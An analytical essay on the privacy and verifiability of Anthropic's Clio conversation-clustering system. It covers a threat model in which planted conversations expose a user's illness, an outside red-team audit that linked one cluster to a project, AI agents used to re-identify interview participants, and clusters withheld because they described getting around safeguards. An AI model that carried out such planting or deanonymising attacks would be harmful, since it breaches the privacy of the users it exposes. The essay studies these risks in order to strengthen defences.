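Sample size is the main reason to doubt it. Each study in Anthropic's 2026 pilot used about 250,000 conversations, more than the largest of these experiments. If users had 100 million conversations during the period a study covered, the target's conversation would have only a 1 in 400 chance of being sampled, and the attacker could not raise that chance.

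A higher minimum of 500 conversations per cluster makes the attack harder still, because the attacker would have to plant about 200,000 for roughly 499 to end up in the sample. Claude also reads only 50 summaries before it describes a cluster, at least in the 2024 version, so it would have a one in ten chance of reading the target's. The attack would then succeed at most about once in 4,000 attempts, even if every other step worked. A target who had discussed the illness in 40 conversations would be more exposed, with about a 10% chance that at least one was in the sample.

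In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic published a threat model, which sets out the harms the company wants to prevent and what it assumes an attacker can do. The harms are linking a named person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about someone, exposing a small group, and revealing an organisation's non-public activities. The document doesn't cover Anthropic's internal use of Clio, including safety runs.

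Anthropic assumes a competent attacker who has the best AI models, any public information, and full knowledge of how Clio works. It concludes that an attack using planted conversations is possible but "so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling, form a tight enough cluster, and get past automated and human review.

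Anthropic considers the risk from dishonest researchers small because they never run Clio themselves or see any conversations, and because Anthropic's staff review every study and try it on WildChat first.

Annamalai and colleagues respond that outside access makes it possible to combine the two threats. A researcher who helped design a study knows its questions and could plant conversations or tell someone else what to plant. Anthropic says it doesn't treat any part of a study's design as secret, but its argument against planting depends on keeping the questions and dates secret until the study ends. Anthropic doesn't say whether the three groups in its pilot knew the dates in advance.

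The researchers also point out that the remaining protection is the difficulty of planting enough conversations, perhaps millions, and that Anthropic reports malicious actors using Claude on that scale, as in the distillation case. They think an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than the one who seems most realistic today.

Anthropic is probably right that the attack is a poor way to learn about any particular person, since it is so unlikely to succeed and a friend who already knows the symptoms could find easier ways to snoop. But in that case, most of the protection comes from random sampling and large clusters. The experiments give little reason to rely on Claude to remove private details when someone is actively trying to defeat it.

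Ted, a blogger who runs a privacy consultancy, takes a position between the two in *Research highlight*. He notes that Tamkin and colleagues missed the danger of planted conversations, even though specialists had known for decades that k-anonymity is vulnerable to this kind of attack. But he also thinks Clio may not need differential privacy, partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly. That reason became much weaker in August 2026, when Anthropic published the clusters from its pilot.

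### The Imperial College London audit

Before releasing those clusters, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, along with the threat model and $1,000 in Claude credits. The testers had two weeks to try to identify users or cause any of the other listed harms, and Anthropic says they couldn't.

They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description kept distinctive phrases from the project's own text. Anthropic doesn't count this as a violation, since the link revealed nothing about who was using the project. A link like this could be more serious for a company's private software, if enough apparently unrelated accounts used it.

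Besides raising its minimum cluster sizes, Anthropic promised to change how Claude writes descriptions so that they repeat less of the distinctive wording in conversations. It also plans to try the testers' linking method on future releases and to keep working with outside testers.

The audit is useful evidence about these particular clusters. It went beyond Anthropic's 2024 test, in which Claude graded the output, because skilled people with a motive to find problems tried to combine the clusters with outside information. But the auditors examined finished clusters, so they couldn't determine what would have happened if someone had planted conversations during the sampling period.

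Anthropic could test that without putting any real user's secrets at risk. Its staff could invent patients, so that they know the right answers, and enter the patients' conversations through test accounts. They could then challenge outsiders to discover the illnesses and allow them to plant conversations of their own.

Publishing clusters is still much safer than publishing conversations. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes using AI agents to re-identify people in a different Anthropic dataset of full transcripts of interviews about AI and work. The participants had agreed to the release, but some were told, as part of the interviewer's script, that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them.

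### The 2026 pilot

The clusters that Imperial tested came from the pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR. Anthropic chose these groups partly because it already knew and trusted them. It paid for the Clio runs, and each group had about 60 days to analyse its results.

The groups chose their own questions. Under the agreements, Anthropic could review their work only to protect users' privacy, withhold information that would help people break its rules, protect its own confidential information, and check the accuracy of the research. It had no right to block findings for being inconvenient, but it did ask for some corrections to how the groups had described Clio's methods.

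These are good terms for a company sharing its own data, though two of the four grounds leave room for judgement. "Confidential information" could cover a lot, and Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which built Clio, had the final say on what to share. But the team told the groups whenever it edited or removed a cluster and briefly explained why.

The clusters that Anthropic edited or removed, because they described ways around its safeguards, made up a larger share of conversations than of clusters:

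| Group | Conversations | Clusters edited or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 from Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

In Stanford's results, the affected clusters were on average more than twice as large as the others. Clio's titles tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in a cluster, so fewer than 4% of conversations may have involved an attempt to get around the safeguards. The Oxford figures also leave out the question that Anthropic dropped because of its wording.

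Anthropic then published the data exactly as the groups had received it. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that the release has 2,077 rows, few enough for one person to read in full.

### What outsiders can verify about how people use Claude

The pilot reduced the risk that Anthropic would ask only questions whose answers suited it. The Stanford group, for example, found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of conversations, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. Anyone can now check whether the published clusters and counts support this finding.

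METR's study of coding overlaps with Anthropic's economic research, so readers will be able to compare the two teams' conclusions about similar data. METR also compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with real completion times from an earlier study of developers, and found the two were correlated. When Anthropic announced the results in August, METR and Oxford hadn't yet finished their reports.

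None of the groups could check whether the clusters matched the conversations. Anthropic drew the samples, ran Claude on them and decided what to remove. If Claude had wrongly described thousands of routine requests as consequential, neither the Stanford researchers nor anyone who downloaded the release could have detected it from the Claude data. The researchers' tests on WildChat offer some reassurance, but people use Claude differently from the chatbot in that dataset.

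Anthropic could let outsiders check its account without giving up its privacy rules. Some users already agree to share their conversations, and researchers could compare Claude's answers about those conversations with the text. With Anthropic's permission, researchers could also plant a known number of harmless conversations on an unusual subject and see whether Clio reports them correctly.

### What outsiders can verify about safeguards

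The pilot offers almost no help here because its data came from research runs and so contains no accounts, bans or classifier flags. A published cluster about a forbidden activity is some evidence that users attempted it, but doesn't show whether a classifier flagged the conversations or Anthropic acted on them. Outsiders therefore can't use the data to confirm that Clio exposed the spam network in 2024, or to find out whether the classifiers still flag CVs.

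The clusters Anthropic withheld would have been the most informative, because they described safeguards failing. Publishing them could teach others how to get past the safeguards, which is a good reason to keep them out of a public release, but not to keep them from every outside expert. Anthropic could show the clusters to a few auditors under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditors could report how many of the weaknesses had been fixed, without describing any of them.

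Anthropic already accepts outside scrutiny of other safety claims. On October 20, 2026, METR published a review of the part of the company's August risk report that covers the danger that its models might act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. Outside reviewers could similarly examine Clio's safety runs by following a sample of suspicious clusters from discovery to decision. They could count how many clusters led to bans or better classifiers, how many turned out to be harmless, and how many conversations staff read in the process.
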